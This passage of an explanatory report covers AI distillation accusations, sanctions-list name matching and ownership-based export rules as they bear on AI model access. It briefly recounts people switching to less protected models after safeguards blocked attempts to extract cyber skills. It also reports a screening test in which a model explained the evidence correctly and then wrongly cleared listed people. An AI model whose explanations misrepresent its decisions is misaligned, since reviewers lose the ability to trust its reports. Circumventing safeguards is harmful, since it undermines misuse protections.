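| MiniMax | over 13 million | no figure | – |
| SenseTime | none | no figure | – |

The September total for Alibaba overlaps with the period the June letter covers, so the two cannot be added. The other figures cover periods of different lengths, so they cannot be used to rank the companies. DeepSeek's total rose about eightyfold between the two disclosures, but nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much of the increase came from more activity and how much from better detection.

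The totals may also include exchanges that were never used to train a model. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as their own models' work. It says Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests this way in ten days, but it could establish only that Moonshot saved "at least a portion" of the exchanges.

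Anthropic saw evidence of training and says Alibaba used transcripts of Claude's reasoning to help train three versions of its Qwen models. It also says its research found that distillation can bring significant gains with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected.

### How strong the evidence is

Anthropic says it is highly confident in its attributions, and it explains them in more detail than BIS does for most Entity List additions. But it has described its evidence without publishing it, so outsiders cannot examine the metadata that Anthropic matched to Moonshot's staff or check whether another reseller customer could have produced that metadata.

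Anthropic also gains if people believe the accusations, because it competes with every company it named. *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* (Liu, 2026) reported that Anthropic used the February findings to argue that China's progress depends partly on American models and so does not show that export controls have failed. By June, when Anthropic was heading for a stock-market listing, Osmonbekov (2026) treated the Alibaba dispute as a question about whether Anthropic could defend its lead over competitors. Fortune (2026) had earlier mentioned the accusations alongside Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. The settlement weakens Anthropic's position as a victim of copying, but it has no bearing on who opened the accounts.

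The accused companies have said little. None of the three labs named in February had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the story. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment from Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, when the paper published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The article quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime, who called distillation a widely used technique and accused Anthropic of trying to hold back Chinese competitors. Anthropic accused SenseTime less than three months after the article appeared.

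Beijing's response was similar. Caixin Global (2026) reported that three US security agencies, the NSA, FBI and CISA, made comparable allegations in September. China's commerce ministry called the allegations "groundless" and a pretext for monopoly, according to The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’*. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that the ministry also described distillation as a neutral technique that American developers use themselves.

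Anthropic agrees that distillation is legitimate in itself and says that leading developers routinely distil their own models. It objects that the Chinese companies distilled its models without permission, through false accounts, so pointing out that everyone distils does not address its complaint.

Other American companies have given Anthropic's account some support. OpenAI told a congressional committee in February that DeepSeek was using its models in the same way, and Anthropic says industry partners observed some of the same actors on their platforms. But OpenAI has much the same commercial interest, so its agreement counts for less than an independent audit would. The evidence is strongest for the claim that large networks of fake accounts were harvesting Claude's answers. The attribution to particular companies is plausible, and unusually specific for an invented accusation, but it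 rests on data that only Anthropic and its partners have seen.

Anthropic can ban an account without settling these questions, because using a false identity or connecting from an unsupported country breaks its terms no matter who is behind the account. The public accusation needs stronger proof because it can influence governments and damage a company's reputation.

### Returning through new accounts

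A ban closes an account, but its user can open another. Anthropic describes reseller networks that replace each account it bans with a new one, and it found one network running more than 20,000 accounts at once. When Anthropic banned a group of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, the traffic quickly moved to a second group. The operator of the biology platform regained access within days of the May bans and was soon working under new identities. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) also describes the return of an influence operation that probably came from Russia.

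Some resellers also profit from the conversations that pass through them. According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, and MiniMax set up its own reseller through a shell company that offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Checking the shell company's name against a list would not have revealed its connection to MiniMax.

A government listing does not by itself stop a company from using an AI model. Zhipu has been on the Entity List since January 2025, but Anthropic says the company was still using Claude through fraudulent accounts in the summer of 2026. Export controls do not cover unauthorised distillation, as Osmonbekov notes, so in practice the developer has to keep Zhipu out itself.

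A list of banned accounts is a poor guide to who has lost access. One company may have held thousands of the accounts, and a dozen strangers who bought access from the same reseller may have shared one. Resellers also use credentials stolen from legitimate customers, so the registered holder of a banned account may be a victim. Some of the people whose requests reached Claude through Moonshot's fraudulent accounts believed they were using Kimi and did not know they were breaking Anthropic's rules.

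A banned user who cannot get back in can also switch to another developer's model. Anthropic says that Zhipu staff tried to extract cyber skills from its Fable model, gave up because of the safeguards, and turned to an older Claude model and another American developer's best model, which they thought had weaker protection. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that people who misuse its models may use different AI models at different stages of their work. One developer's ban does not prevent this unless the others learn of it and recognise the customer.

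## Matching customers against a list

A supplier can know a listed party's full name and still fail to recognise that party among its customers. In 2023 Microsoft settled with OFAC, the Treasury's sanctions office, over dealings with sanctioned parties. According to OFAC, the company's screening missed listed parties' Cyrillic and Chinese names, although many customers in Russia and China had supplied their details in those scripts. Microsoft also held names, addresses and tax numbers in separate databases and did not combine them.

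Screening software normally cleans the names first. It then scores how closely each customer's name resembles each listed name, and flags the pairs that score above a threshold. A second check, often by a person, compares other details such as dates of birth. Every step introduces errors, and on a service with millions of users even a small error rate produces many false matches.

### Cleaning the names

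Cleaning names and addresses removes differences that have nothing to do with identity. In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?*, Allen and Hatfield (2025) converted all text to lower case, deleted punctuation and extra spaces, and expanded common abbreviations, so that "ltd" became "limited". They used 17 such replacements for company names and 37 for street addresses. Each replacement can cause errors. For example, a rule that always expands "St." to "street" turns "St. Mary's Lane" into "street Mary's Lane".

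Personal names are harder to clean, because a name written in Arabic or Cyrillic has no single spelling in Latin letters. Transliteration, the conversion from one script to another, follows different conventions in different countries. *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* (Huyut, 2026) gives the example of Abd al-Rahman, which becomes Abdurrahman in Turkish. Governments record the variants they know. An entry in OFAC's *Counter Terrorism and Iran-related Designations; Counter Narcotics Designations Removals* (2026) lists one man as both "Ghasempour, Saeed" and "Ghasempur, Sa'id", but he could still open an account under a third spelling.

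Some aliases are too vague to search for. OFAC's *Weak Aliases* explains that the SDN list includes nicknames such as "Hassan the Old" because the targets use them, but marks them as weak because screening software would return many false matches. OFAC does not generally expect companies to screen for weak aliases, only to use them to help confirm a match found in another way. This approach suits a bank, which knows its customers' legal names, better than a chat service, which may have only a nickname for a user.

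### Scoring the similarity

The simplest score is edit distance, the number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one name into the other. If the cleaning program also removes spaces, Abd al-Rahman becomes "abdalrahman". Two substitutions, "a" to "u" and "l" to "r", turn that into "abdurrahman". Two edits in 11 letters leave 9/11 of the name unchanged, a similarity of 82 out of 100. If the program keeps the spaces, the distance is four edits in 13 characters and the similarity falls to 69.

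The same calculation gives these scores for other pairs, always dividing by the length of the longer name:

| Listed name | Customer's name | Edits | Score | Same party? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| saeed ghasempour | said ghasempur | 3 | 81 | yes |
| npc international | npc intl | 9 | 47 | yes |
| npc international | nvc international | 1 | 94 | no |

The two company pairs come from test data in Allen and Hatfield's study. The wrong company scores twice as high as the right one because edit distance measures spelling and the two firms' names differ by a single letter. Expanding "intl" to "international" raises the right company's score to 100 but doesn't lower the wrong one's.

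Other scores include Jaro-Winkler, which counts the characters that two names share and gives extra weight to the beginning, and Soundex, which compares how names sound. OFAC has used both in its free search tool since the tool's launch and added a third algorithm in 2021, according to its *What is the difference between the previous version of Sanctions List Search* (2021).

A score based only on names cannot separate two people who have the same name. *OpenSanctions Pairs* (Smith, Sesodia and colleagues, 2026) describes two men on Pakistan's list of proscribed persons who have identical names but different fathers and national identity numbers. The rule-based program tested in the paper scored the pair 0.98 out of 1.

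### The base-rate problem

Suppose an AI company has 100 million accounts, of which 10,000 belong to listed parties. Its screen catches 95% of those 10,000 accounts and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. These numbers are invented, but the error rates would sound low to most buyers. The screen would flag 9,500 accounts correctly and about 500,000 wrongly, so fewer than 2% of its flags would be correct.

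The cause is the rarity of listed parties, who hold one account in 10,000. If *p* is the listed share of accounts, *c* the share of listed accounts that the screen catches and *f* the share of other accounts that it wrongly flags, then:

share of flags that are right = *pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

For half the flags to be right, *f* would have to fall from 0.5% to about 0.0095%, or one wrong flag for every 10,500 innocent accounts. If only 1,000 of the accounts belonged to listed parties, a screen with *f* at 0.5% would still produce 500,000 false matches while finding 950 of those accounts.

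This arithmetic also explains why published false-positive rates seem to contradict each other. A 2025 review by Nie, Liu and Wang, *AI Application in Anti-Money Laundering for Sustainable and Transparent Financial Systems*, puts the rate for traditional rule-based systems at over 95%, whereas vendors of screening software advertise rates below 1%. Vendors usually count the share of innocent customers who are flagged, but a figure above 95% makes sense only as the share of flags that are wrong. The invented screen has a rate of 0.5% on the first measure and 98% on the second. The review's figure is second-hand and mainly concerns suspicious payments, so it is weak evidence about name matching.

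### Moving the threshold

A lower threshold catches more listed parties and more innocent customers. With the same 100 million accounts, and again with invented error rates, three settings might give these results:

| Setting | Listed accounts caught | Listed accounts missed | False matches | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose (catches 99%, wrongly flags 3%) | 9,900 | 100 | 3,000,000 | 0.3% |
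| Middle (catches 95%, wrongly flags 0.5%) | 9,500 | 500 | 500,000 | 1.9% |
| Strict (catches 70%, wrongly flags 0.02%) | 7,000 | 3,000 | 20,000 | 26% |

Moving from the middle to the loose setting finds 400 more listed accounts but also produces 2.5 million more false matches. A chip distributor with 500 customers could easily handle the loose setting, which would give it about 15 names to look up, but a consumer chat service would have too many.

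The same happened with real scores when Allen and Hatfield raised the threshold for conventional matching programs from 80 to 95. A larger share of the flagged pairs were true matches, but the programs found far fewer of the true matches. Raising the threshold does not necessarily remove the worst errors first. With the edit-distance scores above, a threshold of 85 would miss both Ghasempur and Abdurrahman but still flag the unrelated company.

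OFAC (2014) declined to recommend a match-score threshold for its own search tool, because each search has its own facts and users must assess their own risk. Most customers of one commercial product set the threshold at 80%, according to Thomson Reuters' *DPS Search Engine*, while OpenSanctions' *Tuning the matching algorithm* describes a model designed for a default of 0.7. These two numbers are not comparable because each product calculates its score differently.

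### The second check and what a free account lacks

A second check can remove most of the false matches from a weak first screen. Suppose it keeps 90% of the 9,500 true matches and clears 99% of the false ones. About 8,550 true matches and 5,000 false ones remain, so 63% of the remaining flags are correct. But the company has missed 1,450 listed accounts, 500 at the first screen and 950 at the second check. If it closes every account still flagged, 5,000 innocent customers lose their service and need a way to get it back.

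The second check works this well only if it uses new information, because a second program that scores the same names would repeat many of the first one's mistakes. Government entries often contain the necessary details. For example, one man's entry in OFAC's *Iran-related and Counter Terrorism Designations* (2026) gives his name in two scripts, his date of birth, nationality and gender, two passport numbers and a national identity number.

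A bank can compare the details in a list entry with its own records because it collects a legal name, date of birth, address and identity document when a customer opens an account. A free chat account may come with little beyond contact details and whatever name the user typed, so the provider may have no passport number to compare with the one in the government's entry.

Enigma, which sells screening software, reports in *OFAC Watchlist Screens* that its product wrongly flags 0.4% of people when it has their date of birth and 5% when it does not, while catching 99.97% of listed people in both cases. These are the vendor's own results on its own test set. At those rates, screening 100 million accounts would produce 400,000 false matches with dates of birth and 5 million without. An AI company can reduce false matches by asking users for their dates of birth, but a listed person can type a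 false one unless the company also checks a document.

Some listed people are hard to identify even with good customer records, because older entries can lack details that are now routine. In July 2026 OFAC removed 84 entries, some of which had too little information for effective screening, and added identifying details to 22 others, according to the U.S. Treasury Department's *Treasury Announces Second Round of Sanctions Removals, Updates in Modernization Initiative*.

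### Human review

At five minutes per flag, reviewing the 509,500 flags from the first screen would take about 42,000 hours, or roughly 25 people working full time for a year. OFAC (2015) called human intervention critical when software flags a transaction, but wrote that advice mainly for financial institutions, which usually know much more about each customer than a chat service does.

In its guidance on valid matches, revised on 9 September 2026, OFAC asks reviewers to compare the whole entry with everything they know about the customer. A matching surname alone is weak evidence. So is a matching address, because many businesses can share one. If details are missing, the company may need to ask for a birth certificate, driving licence or registration papers. It can complete the transaction if it can reasonably determine that the match is false, and it should record how it decided.

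In the same revision, OFAC stopped telling companies to call a hotline when they found several similarities, and it now states that it does not confirm possible matches or false positives. A company that cannot resolve a flag must therefore either risk a violation or refuse a customer who may be innocent, and a free user brings in little revenue to justify the risk.

Language skills also help in checking matches. After its settlement, Microsoft set up a team to investigate possible matches, whose members could work in 16 foreign languages, including Russian, Chinese, Farsi and Arabic, according to JD Supra.

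Companies can keep a "false hit list" of customers they have already cleared, so that the software stops raising the same alerts. OFAC issued guidance on these lists in 2015 (Winston & Strawn, 2015). Relying on one is risky if the government later adds an alias or date of birth to a listing that does match a cleared customer.

### Screening again when something changes

A customer who passed screening last month may be on a list today. OFAC added names on 7 August, 28 August and 4 September 2026. After earlier list changes, Microsoft failed to rescreen existing customers promptly and so continued to deal with sanctioned parties.

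A company does not have to repeat the whole comparison each time. It can check each entry a government adds against all its customers, and each customer who changes a name or address against all the entries. One new entry with a common name and no date of birth could still produce thousands of false matches on a large service. A software update is another reason to rescreen. When OFAC changed its search tool in 2021, it advised users to repeat their earlier tests because the results might differ.

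### How well matching works in tests

Smith and colleagues released 755,540 pairs of records from sanctions lists and other public sources, labelled by whether the two records describe the same person, company or other subject. In their tests, the rule-based program that OpenSanctions used in production found 99.4% of the true matches, and 84.5% of the pairs it matched were correct. OpenAI's GPT-4o, already an old model by 2026, reached about 99% on both measures.

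These figures would be misleading for customer screening, because 77% of the pairs in the collection are true matches. The separate error rates are more informative. The rule-based program wrongly matched about 62% of the pairs that were really different, and GPT-4o wrongly matched about 4%. Those pairs were unusually hard to tell apart, since a preliminary filter had already removed pairs with nothing in common. OpenSanctions also deliberately set its program's threshold very low, because it preferred giving its analysts extra work to missing matches.

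Allen and Hatfield found a similar advantage for language models on company names and street addresses. Across thresholds from 80 to 95, the larger models produced 92% fewer false positives than the best conventional method and found 11% more true matches. They left out personal names and used only ten countries, whose main languages all use the Latin alphabet, so the test avoided the hardest transliteration problems.

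The models were also more than 10,000 times slower, taking almost half a second per pair. At that speed, comparing 100 million accounts with a single listed name, one after another, would take about 17 months. Allen and Hatfield therefore tried a cascade, in which a conventional program decides the obvious cases and passes only the uncertain ones to a language model. The cascade cut the running time by 45% with almost no loss of accuracy.

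Huyut, who works for a Turkish bank, tested the second check itself in November 2026. He preregistered the study, fixing his hypotheses and tests before running the models on the study data. He built 12,200 synthetic customers from 7,103 entries for people on the British and EU sanctions lists. Of these, 1,200 represented listed people, some with altered spellings or small errors in their dates of birth. The other 11,000 represented people not on the lists, including namesakes with different birth dates and people who shared a listed person's birth date but had a different, similar-looking surname.

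A conventional program first flagged possible matches. Three open-weight models, from the DeepSeek, Qwen and Gemma families, then applied a 291-word bank policy that let them clear a customer only on clear evidence. Huyut compared the models with a simple rule that cleared customers only when the dates of birth conflicted.

The models reduced the work left for human investigators, sending them between 0.6 and 16.9 innocent people for every 1,000 customers screened, compared with 24.4 for the rule. The rule could not clear anyone who shared a listed person's birth date, while the models could often detect that the surname was different. But the models wrongly cleared between 1.5% and 2.2% of the listed people who had been flagged.

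The safety test required each model to miss at most two percentage points more listed people than the rule did. All three models passed at first. Huyut then noticed that the rule had missed some listed people, which should have been impossible. A bug in his data had given 21 of them dates of birth that conflicted with the list, so the rule had correctly cleared them under the policy. Without those 21, the rule missed nobody and none of the models passed, because their extra misses could plausibly have been as high as 2.5 to 3.2 points. Huyut reported both results, but the corrected one is the better guide to safety.

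The models made different kinds of errors. DeepSeek's treated small date errors as conflicts, contrary to the policy. Gemma's mostly mistook variants of a name for different names. Qwen's often described the evidence correctly and then cleared the customer anyway, so a supervisor who read only its explanation would have seen nothing wrong. Huyut suggests letting a rule compare the dates and a model judge only the names, but he did not test that combination. He also recommends that people review a sample of the customers the models clear, since the listed people they miss are in that group.

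Most missed matches occurred before the models reviewed any alerts. The first program raised no alert on the right entry for 83 of the 1,200 listed people, while the models wrongly cleared between 17 and 25 of the rest. The program found every listed person who used an exact name but only 69% of those with Turkish spellings of Arabic-origin names. Adding a method that compares numerical representations of names, including names in their original script, raised this to 74%. Real customers may behave differently from synthetic ones, but a better reviewer cannot recover matches that the first program missed.

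### People, agents and companies

People are the easiest to match when the supplier has good records, because a date of birth does not change. An AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on someone's behalf, has no date of birth, and its owner can rename it, so the supplier has to screen whoever the agent is acting for. If a company that provides agents sends all its customers' requests through one account, the supplier may see a single respectable business without knowing the thousands of people behind it.

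The supplier could require the agent company to screen its own users or to pass on their details, as some of Microsoft's distributors and resellers did when they told it who the end customers were. But a name is of little use if the screening system does not connect it with the company's other records, as Microsoft's case also shows.

Companies can be matched by registration number, address and often website instead of birth date. One firm's entry in OFAC's *Iran-related Designations; Issuance of Iran-related General License* (2026) gives its Istanbul address, website and founding date. Chip sellers usually have fewer and larger customers than a chat service, so they can investigate each one more thoroughly. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, recommend that exporters search corporate filings for links between a buyer and restricted companies.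 They rate this as useful for checking buyers before export but not for monitoring them afterwards.

Filings matter because the name on the list may be that of the customer's owner rather than the customer. Microsoft's screening missed companies at least half owned by sanctioned parties. Those companies were not on the SDN list themselves, so even perfect matching of customer names would not have found them.

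## Extending a listing to the companies a listed party owns

A company on the Entity List can keep buying American goods through a subsidiary if the subsidiary is a legally separate company, BIS has not listed it too, and the goods are not meant for the parent. Under this "legally distinct" standard, as BIS calls it, a listing extends to a branch office but not to a subsidiary with its own registration, even if the parent owns all of it. A listing also generally applies only in the country it names. A Malaysian sales office of a company listed under China is therefore not covered unless BIS lists the office separately or the exporter has information that the goods are going to the Chinese company.

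Under this standard, a listed company can keep its suppliers by setting up a new subsidiary that is not on the list. When BIS published its Affiliates Rule in the Federal Register (2025), it said that it had often issued further rules to name affiliates of listed companies, and that those companies could respond by creating more. Huawei had 131 subsidiaries outside the Entity List's restrictions in the summer of 2025, according to data that the journalists Berman and Chen cite. Matt Axelrod, who formerly ran export enforcement at BIS, complained of "how easy it can be" for a listed company to set up another subsidiary, as Kharon (2025) reports. When BIS listed Megaspeed in November 2026, it had to name the subsidiaries one by one, and any that Megaspeed registers later will not be on the list unless BIS adds them.

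An ownership rule also covers subsidiaries that do not yet exist, but sellers can no longer look up every restricted company by name.

### Three rules compared

The Treasury's rule is the oldest of the three. OFAC's sanctions freeze property, and its *Revised Guidance on Entities Owned by Persons* (2014) explains how they apply to companies owned by blocked persons, meaning people and companies whose property OFAC has frozen. If blocked persons own half or more of a company, OFAC considers them to have an interest in everything the company owns, so the company is also blocked, whether or not its name is on the SDN list. The guidance counts the combined stakes of all blocked owners, including stakes held through other companies. Some programmes, then including those for Cuba and Sudan, also covered companies that a blocked party controlled without owning half.

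BIS copied the 50 percent test in its Affiliates Rule, which took effect on 29 September 2025. It had a different reason for using the test. Export controls concern where goods end up, and BIS treats a company at least half owned by listed parties as a likely channel to them. The rule covers affiliates of parties on the Entity List, the Military End-User List, and parts of the SDN list. It does not cover affiliates of parties on the Unverified List or under denial orders, and it does not apply to American companies with listed owners.

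Anthropic's rule, announced on 4 September 2025, depends on where a company's owners are headquartered rather than on a list. Anthropic refuses to serve organisations whose "ownership structures subject them to control" from places where it does not offer its products, including companies more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered there. Majority ownership is only one form of control under the rule, so Anthropic could also refuse a company with a 40% Chinese owner if it judged that the owner was in control. It justifies the rule by the legal pressure on parent companies, which China can compel to share data or help its intelligence services wherever they operate.

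| | Treasury's 50 percent rule | BIS Affiliates Rule | Anthropic's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners that count | Blocked people and companies | Parties on the Entity List, Military End-User List and parts of the SDN list | Companies headquartered in unsupported regions |
| Threshold | 50% or more | 50% or more | More than 50%, as one case of control |
| Several owners' stakes | Added together | Added together | Not stated |
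| Stakes held through other companies | Count | Count | Count, by an unstated method |
| Effect on the owned company | Frozen property, almost no dealings with Americans | Same export restrictions as its owner | No access to Anthropic's services |
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Suspended until 10 January 2027 | In force |

### Ownership through a chain

Suppose that A, a listed company, owns 60% of B, and B owns 50% of C. There are two ways to decide whether A's listing extends to C.

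Suppose a listed party A owns 60% of B, and B owns 50% of C. A chain test applies the 50% threshold to each link separately, so B is restricted because A owns at least half of it, and C is restricted because B owns half of it. The alternative is to multiply the shares, which gives A 0.60 × 0.50 = 30% of C. That is below the threshold, so C can still buy.

The BIS rule uses the chain test, which counts stakes held by unlisted companies that are themselves restricted through their owners. In one of the rule's examples, two listed companies hold 35% and 15% of a third company, which owns half of a fourth. Multiplying the stakes would give the listed companies only 25% of the fourth company, but the rule still covers it. The Treasury's guidance leads to the same result, since a company half owned by a blocked person is itself blocked, and its own holdings count in full.

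Multiplying the stakes gives A's share of C's profit, while the chain test is closer to measuring A's influence over C, since A can direct B and B can at least block decisions at C. Influence is the better guide if the worry is that C will pass chips to A. The two methods differ more as the chain gets longer. With a 51% stake at every link, A's multiplied share is 26% after two links and 13% after three, but the chain test still covers the last company.

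The chain test can also be more lenient than multiplying the stakes. Suppose A owns 49% of B, B owns 60% of C, and A also owns 30% of C directly. Under the chain test, B's stake does not count because A owns less than half of B. That leaves only A's direct 30%, so C is not restricted. Multiplying gives A 29% of C through B and 30% directly, or 59% in all, so C is restricted.

Anthropic has not published which method it uses, and the words "directly or indirectly" fit either one. If A had its headquarters in Shanghai, B would be over Anthropic's limit. C would be under it by either method, because B's 50% is not more than 50%. If B bought one more percentage point of C, the chain test would bar C, but multiplication would put A's share at 30.6% and let C in.

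### Two owners with a quarter each

If A and D are both listed and each owns 25% of E, both American government rules add the stakes together. The total is exactly 50%, so E is restricted under a test of "50 percent or more". It would not be restricted under a test of "more than 50%", even if Anthropic also adds stakes together.

If both stakes were 26%, the total of 52% would pass either threshold, provided that Anthropic adds them together. Its announcement refers to ownership by "companies", which suggests that it does, but the plural could equally be ordinary phrasing. Whether exactly 50% counts matters in practice because partners in a joint venture often split it equally. Under the BIS rule, a 50–50 venture between a listed Chinese company and a German one would be restricted. BIS initially softened this with a temporary licence of about two months for some ventures with partners from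 the United States and certain other countries.

When a company's owners face different restrictions, the BIS rule applies the harshest one to the company. In the example of the 35% and 15% owners, officials would presume denial for one and judge the other case by case, so the company they own gets the presumption of denial, whichever owner has the larger stake. The footnotes that bring more foreign-made goods under American law also pass down to the company, even if only one owner has a footnote.

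Anthropic also does not publish how it establishes who owns a customer, what counts as control below half, or what it does when it cannot identify a customer's owners. A business with Chinese minority investors therefore cannot work out in advance whether it may build its products on Claude. Anthropic may have good reason to keep its checks private, because customers could arrange their shareholdings to avoid them. It is also unclear how Anthropic treats individual owners. Its percentage clause counts only companies, so a Singapore start-up wholly owned by a Chinese citizen would be covered, if at all, only by the broader language about control.

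### When the exporter cannot find out who owns a customer

Under the Affiliates Rule, an exporter breaks the law if it ships without a required licence to a company that is at least half owned by listed parties, even if it did not know who the owners were. What it knew affects only the size of the penalty. Red Flag 29, the newest entry in BIS's published list of warning signs, applies when an exporter knows that a foreign customer has a listed owner. The exporter must then determine how much of the customer listed parties own. If it cannot, it must obtain a licence wherever the owner's listing would require one, unless an exception applies.

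The licence application has to name the listed owners, describe how the exporter tried to determine their share, and explain why the attempt failed. If BIS finds that the share is below half, it returns the application with a note that no licence is necessary. An unknown share therefore delays the sale by default. A listed stake known to be below half does not trigger the licence requirement, but BIS advises caution and warns that it may list such companies later.

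This duty is hard to meet because no public register records the owners of every foreign company. BIS acknowledged "opaque ownership structures" and poor access to accurate data in some places, and said the task would be especially difficult where a listed company is privately held. It also conceded that the government's Consolidated Screening List would no longer be exhaustive, because it would not show the affiliates. BIS pointed exporters to commercial data vendors and said it might publish guidance about particular companies.

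The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended the rule's amendments to five parts of its regulations, including part 732, where the rule had placed Red Flag 29. On that wording, the Red Flag 29 duty is on hold until 10 January 2027, but law firms including Crowell & Moring advise that it continues. Older duties remain in force, so an exporter who knows that a subsidiary will hand the goods to its listed parent still needs a licence.

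For data centres, a similar duty is already in force. Under the rule of November 2026, a chip supplier is presumed to know of a prohibited use if the data centre will not provide information about its customer checks, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The rule goes by the headquarters of a customer's ultimate parent, and it also covers customers that train or provide models for companies in restricted countries. The suspension of the Affiliates Rule therefore makes less difference to large rentals of AI computing power than to sales of ordinary servers and software.

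### How many companies the BIS rule would cover

WireScreen (2025) counted more than 20,000 Chinese entities covered by the Affiliates Rule, compared with roughly 1,300 China-related parties on the Entity List. The larger figure includes closed companies and companies with revoked registrations, so it overstates the number that could place an order. Only about a third of the listed companies had an active subsidiary above the threshold. Shortly before the rule came out, Kharon estimated that a 50 percent rule would cover thousands of subsidiaries, including hundreds in trade centres such as Singapore, Japan and the European Union, across nearly 100 jurisdictions. Both vendors sell the ownership data that exporters would need, so they benefit from high estimates.

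BIS expected only 245 more licence applications a year from the whole rule. Even if all of them were for sales to China, that would be about one for every 80 of WireScreen's Chinese entities. Both figures can be right, because many affiliates never buy American goods that need a licence. A seller that discovers a listed owner may also drop the customer instead of applying, and BIS's figure would not include that lost trade.

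### Why the rule is on hold

BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule under the Busan truce, six weeks after the rule took effect. In exchange, China suspended its export restrictions on rare earths, metals needed for magnets and electronics. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to extend the truce (Cassidy Levy Kent, *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Until January 2027*, 2026), and China extended its rare-earth waivers to match (AsiaOne, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, 2026).

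Unless BIS acts again, the rule returns on 10 January. BIS has not yet considered the public comments on it, including any on whether the threshold should be below 50%, a question BIS itself asked. National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026) predicts that Washington will keep using the rule in negotiations, which makes its future uncertain. Exporters have to prepare for it anyway, because tracing the owners of thousands of customers takes longer than the notice they are likely to get.

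### The Singapore subsidiaries

In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Google had supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. Both companies confirmed this (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms*). The sales were lawful, although all three parent companies were on the Pentagon's Section 1260H list. Alibaba is challenging its listing in court.

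OpenAI said that it blocks access from mainland China but lets some Chinese-owned companies use its tools in countries where it can enforce safeguards and watch for misuse. The News' *OpenAI, Google sold AI access to blacklisted China firms* quotes the company as telling the Financial Times, "We don't think nationality alone should decide access." OpenAI also disclosed that in June it cut off API access for users affiliated with Alibaba because it suspected distillation. 최's *오픈AI·구글, 美 국방부 블랙리스트 中 기업에 AI 모델 판매*, a Korean account of the investigation, reports that OpenAI disclosed this after the Financial Times began its inquiries. Google said that it offers its services in Hong Kong and Singapore under terms that forbid distillation, and conceded that limiting where it sells is not enough to prevent the practice.

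Chris McGuire, the former official who criticised the Megaspeed listing, argued that companies headquartered in China should not get the most advanced models anywhere in the world. The Affiliates Rule would not achieve that even if BIS brought it back, because it does not extend the Section 1260H list. It also extends a listing only to companies the listed party owns, not to the listed party's parent. BIS has since listed Apex, the Singapore company that buys computing capacity for Alibaba, but the rule would not extend that listing to Alibaba or its other Singapore companies. BIS does advise caution in dealing with the parents of listed companies.

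### The case for ownership rules

Ownership rules remove the cheapest way around a list, since registering another wholly owned subsidiary no longer helps the parent. BIS also argued that a second rule with the same threshold would add less work than a new standard, because exporters already trace ownership to comply with the Treasury's rule. Kharon's findings weaken that argument. It found that almost none of the affiliates had ever appeared on a government list and that most exporters did not screen for them at all.

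The argument from location is even stronger for an AI company. A chat or API service can block requests from Shanghai, but requests from a subsidiary in Singapore look like those of any other local business. A rule based only on location therefore does little to keep a capability from the parent.

### The case against them

A fixed ownership threshold is easy to avoid. Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California told Berman and Chen that 1% can be enough for control in practice, and that a 50% threshold lets Chinese companies "quickly restructure themselves and dodge these rules". Kallang Vision, the invented Singapore company with a 70% owner in Suzhou, could drop below Anthropic's numerical limit if its parent sold a 25% stake to a friendly investor, and nobody at Kallang would have to work differently. OFAC, the Treasury's sanctions office, has met the same tactic. Davis Polk describe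 its guidance on sham transactions, in which blocked people move property into trusts, companies or investment vehicles to hide their continuing interest in it.

A test based on control would be harder to avoid than one based on ownership, but also harder for a seller to apply. Shares can be counted, whereas control may depend on a board seat, a family tie or a loan. BIS chose the ownership test and kept the power to list particular companies below the threshold. The Treasury also warns Americans about companies controlled by blocked people through means other than ownership. Anthropic combines an ownership percentage with a broader standard, which is easier for it because it is choosing its own customers, not writing a rule for others to follow.

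Ownership rules also restrict companies that officials have never examined. A committee must find specific facts about a party before listing it, but an affiliate is restricted because of who owns it. The Affiliates Rule let such a company ask to be excluded from its owner's entry, but BIS has suspended that provision along with the rest of the rule. Sellers may also refuse more customers than the rule requires. Emily Kilcrease, of the think tank Center for a New American Security, told Berman and Chen that this chilling effect "could be substantial".

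Anthropic estimated that the rule would cost it "the low hundreds of millions of dollars" in revenue. One of its executives gave the Financial Times that figure before the rule had been tested, and Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) repeats it. The reports do not give the period it covers. Nicholas Cook, a lawyer who has worked for international firms in China, expected the immediate commercial effect to be modest because many of the affected groups already used Chinese models, according to TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns*. He thought the greater effect might be pressure on other companies to follow. OpenAI and Google had not done so by July 2026, so a subsidiary that Anthropic refused could still buy from its competitors.

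The experience with Alibaba does not show which policy works better. OpenAI allowed some Chinese-owned customers and still suspected Alibaba's users of distillation. Anthropic barred them and says Alibaba harvested Claude through thousands of fraudulent accounts. OpenAI's policy may leave it with more customers who use their real names, which makes them easier to monitor. Anthropic can close an account based on ownership alone, without proving misuse.

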